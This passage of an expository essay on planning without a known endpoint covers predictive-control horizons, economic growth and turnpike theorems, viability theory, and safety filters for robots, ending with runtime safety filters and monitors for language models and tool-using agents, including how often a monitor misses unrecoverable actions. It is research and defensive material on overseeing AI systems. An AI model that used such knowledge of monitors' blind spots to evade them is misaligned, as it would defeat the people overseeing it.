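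*Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, 2014) drops this assumption. It needs the bound γ only near the target, plus a limit on the cost of returning from the starting state. The required horizon then grows slightly faster than that limit. If the cost of returning can reach 100 times the lowest cost of a single step outside the neighbourhood of the target, the controller has to look about 460 steps ahead. The closer the system starts to the edge of the recoverable states, the higher the cost of returning may be. Boccia and colleagues add that a controller with too short a horizon may stay near that edge, because returning has a higher cost than staying over the steps it looks ahead.

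Another, less obvious drawback is that safety now depends on having a target. With a terminal set, the safety half of the proof needed no target. In the proof of Boccia and colleagues, the controller avoids points of no return because its plans lead back towards the target.

Perez and colleagues found a way to shorten the horizon. Their plan has N ordinary steps followed by a tail of M steps, whose costs are multiplied by λ. The engineer still has to show that in some region around the target, however small, a controller that plans only M steps ahead makes its V fall by at least α times the stage cost. If λ is at least 1/α, the weighted tail falls by at least the full stage cost in that region. The standard theorem requires this of a terminal cost, so the tail can serve as one.

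Perez and colleagues argue that the best plan ends in this region without being forced to, provided its cost is low enough. A best plan that ends outside the region never enters it on the way, so each of its N ordinary steps has at least some minimum cost d. Its tail adds more than λβ, where β is the largest tail cost, before weighting by λ, that the region allows. So if the best plan from a state has a total cost of no more than Nd + λβ, it must end inside the region. The states that pass this test form a certified region, in which the controller always has an allowed plan and reaches the target.

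A larger λ enlarges the certified region, but the total cost can then be up to λ times the ideal. Whatever the value of λ, the region includes only states from which the system can reach the neighbourhood of the target within N steps.

The paper's numerical example shows why that limit matters. The state is a pair of numbers, the first of which must stay between −10 and 10 and the second between −1 and 1. At each step the second number is added to the first and then doubles, and the controller can correct the two by up to 1 in total. The example uses 10 ordinary steps and a tail of 6, with α = 0.76, so any λ above about 1.31 is large enough.

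From the state (−10, 1), holding the second number at 1 uses up all of the controller's correction, so the first number rises by 1 at every step. The system stays within its limits for twenty steps but cannot avoid breaking one at the twenty-first. A planner looking 16 steps ahead would find an allowed plan from this state, but the certified region excludes the state however large λ is.

### Four water tanks that settle if left alone

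A controller that doesn't look far enough ahead can do worse than no controller at all. The standard example is a four-tank system that Raff, Huber and colleagues (2006) studied experimentally in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of a Four Tank System*. Two pumps supply the tanks with water. Each pump sends part of its flow straight into one of the lower tanks and the rest into an upper tank, which drains into the other lower tank. If the pumps run at a constant rate, the water levels settle without a controller.

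*Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (2019) points out that predictive control without a terminal condition can destabilize this plant if the horizon is too short. In that paper's simulations, such a controller made the levels diverge. *On the design of terminal ingredients for data-driven MPC* (2021) similarly reports that, in a simplified simulation, the plant was stable with a terminal cost and unstable without one. Even reasonably long horizons can fail, according to *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (2021).

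The delay in the upper tanks probably explains much of this. In Köhler and Allgöwer's version, an error in a lower tank counts 100 times as much as the same error in an upper tank, and pump use is barely penalized. A short plan can therefore correct the lower tanks quickly but leave the upper ones at the wrong level. That water reaches the lower tanks after the plan has ended, and the next plan has to correct the resulting error, perhaps causing another of the same kind. A heavier penalty on pump use also restored stability in the 2019 simulations, which fits this explanation.

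Köhler and Allgöwer worked out how far ahead a controller has to look before theory guarantees stability near the target. Their controller acts every three seconds. They found that γ is at most about 74 for horizons of up to 30 steps. The second row of the table assumes that γ stays at 74 for longer horizons.

| Design | Guaranteed horizon | In time |
|---|---|---|
| No terminal condition, older formula | More than 600 steps | More than 30 minutes |
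| No terminal condition, Grüne's formula | 318 steps | 16 minutes |
| Last step weighted 500 times, 20 steps of each plan carried out | 132 steps | 6.6 minutes |
| Five free steps, then 25 steps under a known stabilizing controller | 30 steps | 1.5 minutes |

The last design, Köhler and Allgöwer's own, needs to look only a twentieth as far ahead as the first because the engineer supplies a controller already known to stabilize the plant near the target. These horizons are proven to work, and shorter ones may work in practice. But the fact that the plant is harmless when left alone is no evidence that a given short horizon will work.

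### The time AI developers would need to recover

The formulas with γ don't carry over to AI development, because they concern arrival at a target and nobody has agreed on one. The argument about the car's top speed doesn't depend on a target, but to rely on it, AI developers would need some estimate of how long it takes to recover from a bad step, and a planning horizon longer than that.

Recovery would include noticing the problem, deciding what to do, withdrawing the model and undoing the changes it had already caused. A company can measure part of this by timing a drill in which it removes a model from its own servers. Other parts have no obvious upper limit. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and if that could lead to disaster, no horizon would be long enough. Recovery may also take longer with each generation of models as more people and institutions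 depend on them.

Developers could try to plan more than about one AI model generation ahead, but a longer horizon helps only if predictions stay accurate that far out. In *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*, a controller that balanced a pendulum using a simplified model of it had a stability guarantee with horizons of three, four and five steps, but not six. Forecasts of AI development are far less reliable than a simplified model of a pendulum.

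The alternative to looking further ahead is to lower the top speed. A planner that looked only two steps ahead was safe when the car never moved faster than 2 metres per step. If AI developers can forecast reliably only six months ahead, they would have to take only steps that they could recognise as mistakes and reverse within that time.

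## Economic planning with no known end date

Economists faced an unforeseeable endpoint when they asked how much a country should save. Saving means consuming less now to produce more later, so the best amount depends on how long the country will last, which nobody knows. A participant at a Vatican study week on development planning, recorded in *Semaine d'étude sur le rôle de l'analyse économétrique*, suggested that economists had probably turned to infinite horizons because any finite one is arbitrary and leaves open how much capital should remain at the end. Yet planners with short horizons can sometimes do nearly as well as those with infinite ones, and a small model shows when.

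### The best share to save

In a special case of the growth model that William Brock and Leonard Mirman published in 1972, a country divides its output each period between consumption and capital. Capital k produces output k^α in the next period and is used up. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the capital less than doubles the output. The planner values consumption c at ln c and multiplies that value by a discount factor β for each period of delay. The best share to save depends only on the product a = αβ.

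To find this share, start at the end. In the last period saving is pointless, so the planner consumes everything. One period earlier, the planner maximizes ln c + β ln(k^α), which equals ln c + a ln k. With logarithms, the best split is in proportion to the weights, here 1 and a, so the planner saves a/(1 + a) of output. One period earlier still, capital helps in two later periods and its weight is a + a². With n periods left after this one, the best share is

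(a + a² + … + aⁿ) / (1 + a + … + aⁿ) = a(1 − aⁿ) / (1 − aⁿ⁺¹)

| Periods left after this one, n | Share saved if a = 0.3 | Share saved if a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.730 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.884 |
| 34 | 0.300 | 0.940 |
| No end | 0.3 | 0.95 |

If a is 0.3, a planner with three periods left saves almost the same share as one with three hundred, so not knowing the end date hardly matters. If a is 0.95, the share doesn't come within one percentage point of its limit until there are at least 34 periods left, because today's saving affects output for a long time and the planner cares about that output.

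A planner could instead replan every period, always looking the same number of periods ahead. With a = 0.3 and n = 1, every plan is to save 23% now and consume everything next period. But each new plan postpones consuming everything by another period, so the country saves 23% forever. If α is 1/3 and β is 0.9, its long-run consumption is less than 4% below that of a planner with an infinite horizon. Replanning keeps the planner from ever carrying out the wasteful part of its plans, whereas in Teel's example it kept the controller from ever carrying out the good part.

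Short horizons do more damage when a is 0.95. A planner who always looks ten periods ahead saves 88% of output instead of 95%, and output settles at about a quarter of the level it would otherwise reach, or less. A planner who looks only at the current period saves nothing, whatever a is, so the country consumes its whole output at once and has none in the next period.

Even this last planner could save the right share by putting a value on the capital left over. The correct value is a/(1 − a) times ln k, so the weight on ln k is 0.43 when a is 0.3 and 19 when a is 0.95. This value serves the same purpose as the terminal cost in predictive control. But to set it, the planner has to know how the economy will work in every period the plan leaves out.

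An AI company that judged each release only by its earnings before the next one would be in this position. It would have no reason to fund security or safety research whose benefits come later, even if it replanned more often.

### The motorway in the middle of a long plan

In 1958 the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow compared growth plans to a long drive, on which a driver takes the motorway even if it is a detour at both ends. Theorems expressing this idea have been called turnpike theorems ever since, after the American word for a toll road. Lionel McKenzie helped develop them.

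*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) illustrates the idea with a fishery. The density of fish, x, changes at a rate of x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate, between 0 and 5. The planner minimizes a running cost of x + 2u − 2xu, which mainly rewards a large catch. The best density to hold indefinitely is 2.75. If the density starts at 0.5, the best plan is to stop fishing until it reaches 2.75. If it starts at 4.5, the best plan is to fish at the maximum rate until it falls to 2.75. Both plans then hold the density there until shortly before the end, when fishing rises to the maximum because the planner places no value on the fish that remain. A longer horizon only lengthens the time spent at 2.75.

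A problem has the turnpike property if, for any given distance, the number of steps the best plan spends farther than that from the turnpike stays below a fixed limit, however long the plan is. Faulwasser and Grüne give two conditions that together guarantee this. The first is that the planner can steer the system to the turnpike from every starting state considered. The second is that the problem is strictly dissipative. Roughly, this means that the system can do better than the turnpike only by using up a limited store, as overfishing uses up fish, and that every step spent away from the turnpike carries an extra penalty.

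The proof compares the total cost of the best plan with that of a plan that goes to the turnpike and stays there. Over T steps, the second plan costs at most T times the turnpike's running cost, plus a constant. If the best plan spent more and more steps away from the turnpike as T grew, its extra costs would eventually exceed any constant, and it would no longer be the best.

*Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints* (Grüne, 2013) showed that a controller that replans, instead of following a single long plan, can get close to the turnpike without being given its location. In one example, a quantity x doubles at every step, the controller adds a correction u, and x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The cost is u², so the lowest-cost policy over an infinite future is to bring x to zero and leave it there.

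If x starts at 0.5, a five-step plan takes it through about 0.27, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.27, then back to the limit of 0.5, because nothing after the fifth step counts. But the controller carries out only the first step before it replans, so x settles at about 0.047. With ten-step plans, it settles at about 0.0015.

Like Grüne's minimum-horizon formula, this result assumes that there are no points of no return. It also assumes that the turnpike is a steady state. Müller and Grüne (2016), in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints for optimal periodic behavior*, gave a counterexample showing that ordinary replanning can fail for systems that do best by cycling. Faulwasser and Grüne wrote in 2020 that a thorough general treatment of randomness was missing, although *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) cites later results for some systems with random disturbances.

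### Opening moves that suit many end dates

A planner who doesn't know the end date needs an opening move that will look good once the date is known. In 1973, Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees called plans with this quality "agreeable". In abstracts collected in the University of Warwick's *Growth and Exhaustible Resources*, Hammond explains that a planner only has to choose an "overture" at first, and that an agreeable plan is nearly optimal if the horizon is long and the planner learns it far enough in advance.

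In the savings example, saving the share a is agreeable. Suppose a is 0.3 and the planner saves 30% this period, then learns the end date and follows the best plan for it. If three periods remain after this one, having saved the wrong amount is as bad as losing 0.01% of this period's consumption. If one period remains, it is as bad as losing about 1.5%. If this was the last period, the planner has wasted 30% of output. With a at 0.95, saving the share a is still as bad as losing about 25% of this period's consumption when ten periods remain.

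Hammond later extended the idea to economies with many kinds of capital. The limit of the best plans for longer and longer horizons is often agreeable. If the technology is convex, so that a mixture of two feasible production plans is also feasible, and the welfare function is strictly concave, any agreeable plan must be that limit. But whether the best plans approach a limit depends on the model. *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan* (Dutta, 1991) reviews the literature on that question.

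The need for advance notice is a problem for AI development. If gradual progress could end abruptly in a system that nobody can control, starting with a plan suited to a long transition would be acceptable only if people saw the change coming early enough to switch plans.

Factory managers sometimes get a stronger result, in which the distant future has no effect on today's best decision. Langholm (1962) credits the economist Svennilson with defining the relevant horizon as the first break in the links between periods that frees today's decision from what comes later. In operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions, a *forecast horizon* is a number of periods beyond which nothing can change the best first decision.

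Suppose a factory pays £100 to set up a production run and £1 to store one unit for a week. Customers will want 150 units in week 5. Making those units even one week early would cost £150 in storage, which is more than a new set-up, so the factory should start a new run in week 5 whatever demand comes later. It can then make everything for week 5 and beyond in that run or a later one, so the best plan for weeks 1 to 4 doesn't depend on later demand. This argument works only if each unit costs the same to produce and the factory can make any number of units in a week. If it could make only 100 units a week, it would have to start early, and the plan for weeks 1 to 4 could no longer be separated from the plan for later weeks.

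*Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* classifies more than 200 papers on such questions, most of them about stocks, production and capacity. *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* reports that the horizons in its numerical tests tended to be short, covering only a few orders, and that the method relatively rarely failed to find one. Kleindorfer and Kunreuther (1978) reached a similar conclusion for uncertain demand in *Stochastic Horizons for the Aggregate Planning Problem*, based on one illustrative example.

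In some investment problems, the horizon doesn't matter. Tesfatsion's *Global optimality of myopic economic decisions* cites work by Mossin and Hakansson on the preferences for which an investor who cares about final wealth can optimize one period at a time. Such an investor can rearrange the whole portfolio every period, so today's choice affects later ones only through total wealth. AI developers can't undo past releases so easily, and AI development has no obvious counterpart to the factory's week 5.

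### Staying within limits for ever

Viability theory needs no target. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, who set it out in a 1990 survey and a 1991 book, asked only whether a system can stay within given limits for ever. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines the *viability kernel* as the set of all starting states from which it can. In predictive control terms, the kernel is the largest invariant set within the constraints. A system in an allowed state outside the kernel will eventually break the limits, however it is steered.

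*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the theory to a lake that farming can make eutrophic, meaning so rich in nutrients that algae take over. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the lake loses half its phosphorus each year and then receives L tonnes from farms. The lake must never hold more than 20 tonnes of phosphorus. The farmers need L to be at least 4 tonnes to make a living, and they can change it by at most 1 tonne a year.

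Suppose the lake holds 10 tonnes, half the limit, and last year's inflow was 13 tonnes. If the farmers cut the inflow by 1 tonne each year, the lake will hold 17, 19.5, 19.75 and 18.9 tonnes over the next four years and stay safe after that. If last year's inflow was 14 tonnes, the same cuts will leave the lake with 18 tonnes and then 21, which is over the limit. The lake looks equally healthy today in both cases, but in the second the farmers can't cut the inflow fast enough to save it.

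Computing the exact kernel can be difficult, but *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) describes how to approximate it from outside and from inside. Checking only a fixed number of years ahead gives a set that is too large. A one-year check would accept the lake with an inflow of 14 tonnes, but a two-year check would reject it. Any invariant set within the limits contains only safe states, but may be too small. One such set for the lake is an inflow of between 4 and 10 tonnes and a content of at most 20. Half of 20 plus 10 is 20, so holding the inflow steady always keeps the lake within its limit. This rule excludes some safe states, but a manager can verify it with one line of arithmetic, without predicting the next fifty years.

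Within the kernel, people can keep changing their minds about whether they want clearer water or more farming. Viability theory therefore suits an unknown destination better than turnpike theorems do, but it doesn't help people choose between viable paths.

It also offers less help once the system has left the kernel. According to the lake study, people then have to redefine the problem or study resilience, meaning whether the system can recover after breaking its limits. For AI, breaking the limit means an irrecoverable catastrophe, so recovery is impossible by definition.

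### A target that the controller revises

A controller with a terminal condition may have no allowed plan after someone changes its target. Limon and Ferramosca (2024), in *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking*, note that neither feasibility nor stability is then guaranteed. For example, suppose a car is moving at 3 metres per step and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step each time. Its planner looks three steps ahead and must end every plan with the car standing still at the passenger's destination. The only plan that stops the car in time moves it 2, 1 and then 0 metres, so the destination has to be exactly 3 metres ahead. If the passenger now asks for a place 20 metres ahead, the planner has no allowed plan.

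Engineers used to put a separate unit in front of the controller to moderate such requests, as *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) recounts. In 2008 Daniel Limon and others published a design in which the controller does this itself by choosing an *artificial target*. This target must be within the limits and must be a state in which the system can rest. The controller plans a path to the artificial target, with a penalty for the distance between that target and the real one.

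The car's planner can now end each plan at any place where the car can stop. It first chooses a place 3 metres ahead as an artificial target, and the car moves 2 metres. From speed 2 the car could stop 1, 2 or 3 metres further on, and the planner chooses 3 if the penalty on the distance to the destination is heavy enough. The artificial target keeps moving forward until it reaches the passenger's destination. If the destination lay beyond the cliff, the car would stop at the edge.

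*Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (Krupa, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theorems. For a linear system, if the controller has an allowed plan now, it will also have one at the next step, even if the target changes to an impossible one. This is because the real target appears only in the cost function, not in the constraints. If the target then stays fixed, the system converges to the resting state closest to it, or to one just inside the limits if that closest state lies on them. The controller can also start from more states, since it only needs to reach some resting state within its horizon. Other versions cover nonlinear systems and disturbances within a known bound.

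A short horizon can make the controller slow. Krupa, Limon and Alamo (2020), in *Harmonic based model predictive control for set-point tracking*, warn of poor performance when the horizon is too short. The car, for example, never goes faster than 2 metres per step because every plan must bring it to rest within three steps.

Companies and governments could revise their aims for AI in the same way if every plan ended in an arrangement they could keep up indefinitely. An artificial target of this kind resembles a waystation for society, but it is chosen for its closeness to the current goal rather than its value under many goals. The theorems assume that the engineer knows which states the system can rest in, and nobody has shown that AI development has such a state while several companies and countries compete.

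### What the planner still has to know

There are several kinds of ignorance about an endpoint, and most of these results deal with only one.

| What is unknown | What can still work | What people must know |
|---|---|---|
| The end date | Agreeable plans, turnpikes, forecast horizons | How the system works, what they value, and sometimes the date in good time |
| The target, or next year's target | Artificial targets | How the system works, its limits and its resting states |
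| All goals beyond the limits | Viability theory | How the system works and its limits |
| Exactly how the system works | Robust control | How large the errors can be |
| Which states are possible | None of these theorems | |
| What counts as good or bad | None of these theorems | |

The savings example shows that planning is harder when you don't know how the system works than when you don't know when the plan will end. A planner who knows that a is 0.3 can save close to the right share without knowing whether the plan will last three periods or three thousand. But if a could be either 0.3 or 0.95, the planner can't tell whether to save 30% or 95%, and a longer horizon doesn't help. RAND's *Horizon in a Simple Model of Economic Growth* observes that growth plans often set targets further ahead than anyone can reasonably estimate technology, so a plan that looks good now may look wasteful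 in hindsight. AI development changes the technology that its planners would have to estimate.

People can't write down the right constraints if they don't know which states are possible. A limit on phosphorus, however strict, doesn't protect against a chemical that nobody has invented yet, because a safety margin covers only the quantity being limited.

The turnpike depends on what people value. When Faulwasser and Grüne give the fishery an objective that penalizes any distance from a density of 3.64, the best density to hold becomes 3.64 instead of 2.75. Agreeing only on limits may not be enough, because everyone's limits together can leave no viable state. If swimmers insisted on at most 12 tonnes of phosphorus in the lake and farmers insisted on an inflow of at least 7 tonnes a year, the lake would drift towards 14 tonnes or more, and no starting state would satisfy both groups for ever.

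An open-ended future can undermine the standard used to judge plans. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* summarizes the economist Tjalling Koopmans's finding that some ways of weighing later welfare against earlier welfare work over any finite period but leave nothing to maximize over an infinite one. In the discussion, one participant described a colleague's view that people should change their ethical notions when these conflict with a growth model. The participant preferred to conclude that something was wrong with the model.

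People who disagree about goals may still agree on the next step. Both objectives favor letting the stock grow at a fish density of 0.5, but at a density of 3, one favors more fishing and the other less. So agreement is easiest while the present state is far from what anyone wants, and it may not last. AI developers could look for actions that are good under many standards, and better security for model weights may be one. But no theorem guarantees that such actions exist at every step, or that a series of them avoids points of no return.

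To see that a plan should place some value on what is left over, planners need to know only that something comes afterwards and that it matters. Saving nothing is a mistake whether a is 0.3 or 0.95, and whether the plan has one more period to run or a thousand. But deciding how much to set aside also requires a figure for a, which nobody has for AI development.

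## Robots that must stay safe in places they have not mapped

The planner that stopped at the cliff had the location of the edge. Suppose the same car drives in fog and sees only 10 metres ahead. When it moves v metres, it must still be able to stop on ground that it saw before the move. The move covers v metres and stopping from speed v takes another v(v − 1)/2, for a total of v(v + 1)/2. At speed 4 the total is exactly 10 metres and at speed 5 it is 15, so the car can hold a speed of at most 4.

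The rule is never to enter a state from which you can't stop within the area you have already seen. The driver needs to know how well the brakes work, but not where the cliff is or whether there is one. If the car starts 20 metres from the edge at speed 4, as before, and always moves as far as the rule allows, it first moves 4, 4 and 4 metres. The edge is then in view, 8 metres ahead, and the car moves 3, 2, 2 and 1 metres and stops at the edge. It covered the same distance in six moves when the driver knew from the start where the edge was, so the fog added one move.

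The fog slows the car much more on a long open road, because a car with a clear view could keep speeding up. To hold a speed of 8, the car would have to see 36 metres ahead, nearly four times as far as it would need to see at a speed of 4.

### A filter that keeps a way out

Engineers often put this rule into a separate component called a *safety filter*, which sits between a controller and the machine. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it as a supervisor that monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when they could lead to catastrophic failure. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) divides a filter into a fallback, a monitor that judges each proposed action, and a rule for when to intervene.

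Suppose a driver in the fog asks for speed 5. Moving 5 metres and then braking to a stop would take 15 metres in total, but the driver can see only 10, so the filter brakes instead. If the driver asks for speed 3, the filter does nothing.

The shifted-plan argument proves that this works. Every action the filter passes leaves a fallback available. At the next step, either the new action also leaves one, or the filter rejects it and carries out the fallback it already has. As with a terminal set, this holds however the controller chose its action, so an engineer can put a filter around a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the engineer understands the machine the network controls.

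Some filters reduce the check to one number, given by a *control barrier function*, which is zero or more in safe states and negative elsewhere. For the car at the cliff, this number is the room to spare. The filter passes only actions that keep it at zero or above, and usually also limits how much of it a single step can use up, so the machine slows gradually as it nears the boundary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on an F-16 jet.

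### Two plans with the same first move

A drone in an unmapped building could follow the fog rule by making every plan end with a stop inside the area it has seen. This tends to make the drone overly cautious, because its first move has to allow for a stop that it will probably never make.

*Autonomous UAV Navigation in an Unknown Environment via Multi-Trajectory Model Predictive Control* (Saccani and Fagiano, 2026) describes a method, first presented by the same researchers in 2021, in which a drone plans two paths at once. The safe path stays inside the area known to be free and ends with the drone at a standstill. The other path heads for the target and may cross areas the drone hasn't seen. Both paths must begin with the same action. The drone carries out that action, scans its surroundings again and plans two new paths. This way it avoids slowing down unnecessarily when the unseen area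 turns out to be clear, and it can still follow the safe path to a stop if there is a wall.

The controller scores only the path towards the target, so the drone doesn't trade safety against speed within a single plan. In Saccani and Fagiano's simulations, this approach outperformed an ordinary controller that plans only one path.

The drone measures distances with a laser scanner and represents the free space as a polygon. It starts with a small polygon around itself and pushes the corners outwards, one at a time, until pushing further would include an obstacle. The polygon has no inward dents, which makes planning fast but leaves out some free space. The next polygon may therefore exclude part of the last safe path, even though nothing in the building has moved. Saccani (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control for constrained navigation of autonomous vehicles* that recursive feasibility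 fails when constraints change unpredictably like this.

The drone stores the old polygon and plans in it if it can't find an allowed plan in the new one. The old polygon was known to be free of obstacles, so this restores the guarantee, but only if the obstacles don't move. Saccani and Fagiano note that moving obstacles would require further assumptions and a different approach.

### Widening the known area

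A robot that only avoids danger may never learn that most of a building is harmless. In 2016, Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause published a method for expanding the set of places a robot knows to be safe, and tested it on a simulated Mars rover. The robot takes measurements in places it already knows to be safe and uses them to work out which neighbouring places must also be safe.

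Suppose the danger at each point can be measured as a number, the robot can survive a danger of up to 10, and the danger changes by at most 2 per metre. If the robot measures 4 where it stands, everywhere within 3 metres must be safe, because the danger can't rise by more than 6 over that distance. It walks 3 metres and measures 7, so it can safely go another 1.5 metres. There it measures 9, so it can go only another half metre. Even without a map, the robot takes shorter steps as it approaches the danger.

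The robot must also be able to get to a place and back before the method adds it to the safe set, because a rover that slides down a gentle slope may end up in a safe hollow it can't climb out of. The argument depends on danger rising by no more than 2 per metre. At a sheer drop, the danger might rise by 8 within one metre, and the robot would go over the edge while following its rule correctly. For AI, the corresponding limit would be on how much more dangerous a system can become for a given increase in capability, and nobody knows of such a limit.

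A robot that repeats a task can use its own past runs instead, as Ren and colleagues did with a racing car. Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli had earlier used a simpler terminal set, made up of the states the system had passed through on successful runs. Each new plan must end in one of those states, because from there the system can always repeat what it did before.

The car in the fog can do the same. On its first run, it stopped safely after being 1 metre from the edge at speed 2. On the second run, a planner that looks five steps ahead can choose moves of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 metres, which end in that same state. The car then arrives in six moves instead of seven, as fast as it would without fog. It can rely on memory instead of sight only because the road is the same on both runs.

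### Seeing a fall ten steps before it happens

Robots that learn by trial and error pose a harder problem, because some errors break them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) examines how far ahead such a robot must look. It assumes that once the robot passes a point of no return, harm follows within a fixed number of steps, H, whatever the robot does. For a car, H is the time it takes to stop. The engineer may not know H, but the robot should ideally look more than H steps ahead.

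The robot learns by collecting rewards, and rewards lose value by a factor γ for each step of delay. Thomas and colleagues subtract a penalty C at every step after a failure, for ever. They proved that, with an accurate model, the best policy never takes an unsafe action if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. The table uses rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

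| Steps until harm, H | Penalty needed per step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |

A small penalty is enough when harm soon follows the point of no return, but the penalty has to grow exponentially with the delay, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty almost to nothing. If the penalty is too small, a robot would pass that point even if it predicted the harm, because the reward comes first.

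In practice the robot has to learn its model too. The theorem then applies only if the model predicts a range that always contains the truth and the robot plans for the worst case in that range. Thomas and colleagues found that planning for the worst case made their robots too cautious to explore, so they averaged the predictions of several neural networks instead, which means their theorem doesn't cover the robots they tested.

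The tests used four simulated robots, called Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Hopper, Ant and Humanoid had to move forward without falling over, and Cheetah had to do so without touching its head to the ground. The robots learned partly from predicted futures ten steps long. Over five training runs per method, they earned at least as much reward as robots trained with several other safety methods, with far fewer failures. They still fell sometimes. Raising the penalty reduced falls but slowed learning.

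Predicting ten steps ahead is enough for a walking robot, because a robot that has lost its balance soon hits the ground. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem for slower harms, because errors accumulate as the robot feeds each prediction back into its model to make the next one.

### What it costs to fall back

In *model predictive shielding*, before the robot carries out an action, the filter predicts the resulting state and simulates a backup controller to check whether it could bring the robot safely to rest from there within a fixed number of steps. If not, the backup controller takes over. This keeps the robot safe even while it is still learning, but the backup controller can usually only brake.

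*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this reduces performance and proposed a better fallback. When the filter rejects an action, a planner searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding path that passes only through states from which braking would still work. The planner uses what the robot has learned so far to estimate the reward after the fifth step. If it finds no such path, the robot brakes as before.

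Eight of the thirteen tests involved moving obstacles. In the hardest ones, two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening, surrounded the goal. The table shows three of the tests and the average of all eight, with five training runs for each test.

| Test | Interventions per episode, braking only | Interventions per episode, with planner | Reward, braking only | Reward, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
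| One rotating wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick rotating walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Average of all eight | 90.4 | 21.3 | 7.3 | 11.9 |

The robot whose only fallback was braking kept backing away from the first opening and seldom learned to go through it. In many tests the filter intervened more often as training continued, because the robot had learned to head straight for the goal and kept reaching the same obstacle. Robots that had the planner could learn from the detours it took.

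Three other methods had no filter and only discouraged violations during training. In the tests with moving obstacles, they averaged up to 12 safety violations per episode, and none earned a positive reward. Harsh penalties had taught those robots to stay away from both the obstacles and the goal.

Both filters guarantee safety only if the world has no randomness and the robot has a perfect model of it. The better fallback takes about 0.4 seconds for each step on which the planner runs, although Banerjee and colleagues say their code could be much faster.

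More recent work tries to learn filters directly from camera images, where nobody can write down the model. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) identifies two faults in such filters. If a yes-or-no classifier defines failure, the safety estimate jumps instead of falling gradually as danger approaches. And if the filter learns only from the fallback's behaviour, it misjudges the actions the ordinary controller proposes, which are the ones it has to check. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) adds a way to state the constraint in words, so one filter can enforce different limits without retraining.

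### Filters for language models

Bajcsy and Fisac proposed applying safety filters to chatbots. In their example of a child heating food, the filter would make the chatbot suggest a microwave-safe bowl. They have since helped build a filter for language models, which Pandya and colleagues describe. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a filter built for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a controller that works inside the model.

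| Source | State | Failure set | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | The model's internal summary of recent text | A collision, or a shopping basket over budget | A learned recovery policy |
| Baheri and Wei | A few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files | A harmful, irreversible tool call | Halt and hand over to a person |
| Amo Alonso and Pavone | Activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text | A measured feature, such as negativity, outside a chosen range | No separate fallback, only the smallest correction that restores the range |

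#### Recovering instead of refusing

Most existing filters for language models can only refuse. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing is not a safe fallback for an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. They trained a small language model to predict whether an action would lead to a later failure and to choose a better action.

In the main test, a model steers a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. When the new filter did all the driving, it reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A filter with direct access to the simulated world reached the goal in 85% and failed in 13%. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum and no special training, reached it in 40% and failed in 59%. In a smaller test, the filter had to get a shopping basket under $50 by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight baskets, as did GPT-4o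 without special training.

These filters lack the guarantee that the car in the fog had. That guarantee requires the monitor to recognize every action the fallback can't recover from, but in the driving test it recognized only 56% of them and wrongly classified the rest as recoverable.

Pandya and colleagues also compared their filter with one that could only stop. The stop-only filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because each simulation ended as soon as it triggered a stop, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Its monitor had learned to predict danger only one step ahead, so it often detected danger too late, even when the researchers gave the filter a recovery policy.

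In another of their tests, a language model played a human driver, and the filter could only give spoken advice. Failures fell from 55% to 25% of runs. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 68% to 57%. A fallback that depends on someone else's cooperation is weaker than one that acts directly, such as a brake, and most of what an AI company or regulator can do in an emergency depends on other people.

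#### Allowing only what the logs support

Baheri and Wei come closer to a guarantee by reducing everything the agent has done to a short list of facts. They use logs of earlier tasks to estimate how each tool call changes those facts, then calculate the highest probability of harm that any controller could cause within a fixed number of steps with the filter in place.

The calculation treats missing evidence as possible danger. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the filter has to cover 20 combinations of facts and actions with 95% confidence. If the logs show 1,000 uses of the action and no harm, the filter still uses an upper limit of 5.8% for the risk. That limit falls to 1.8% after 10,000 harmless uses, and it is 100% if the action never appears in the logs.

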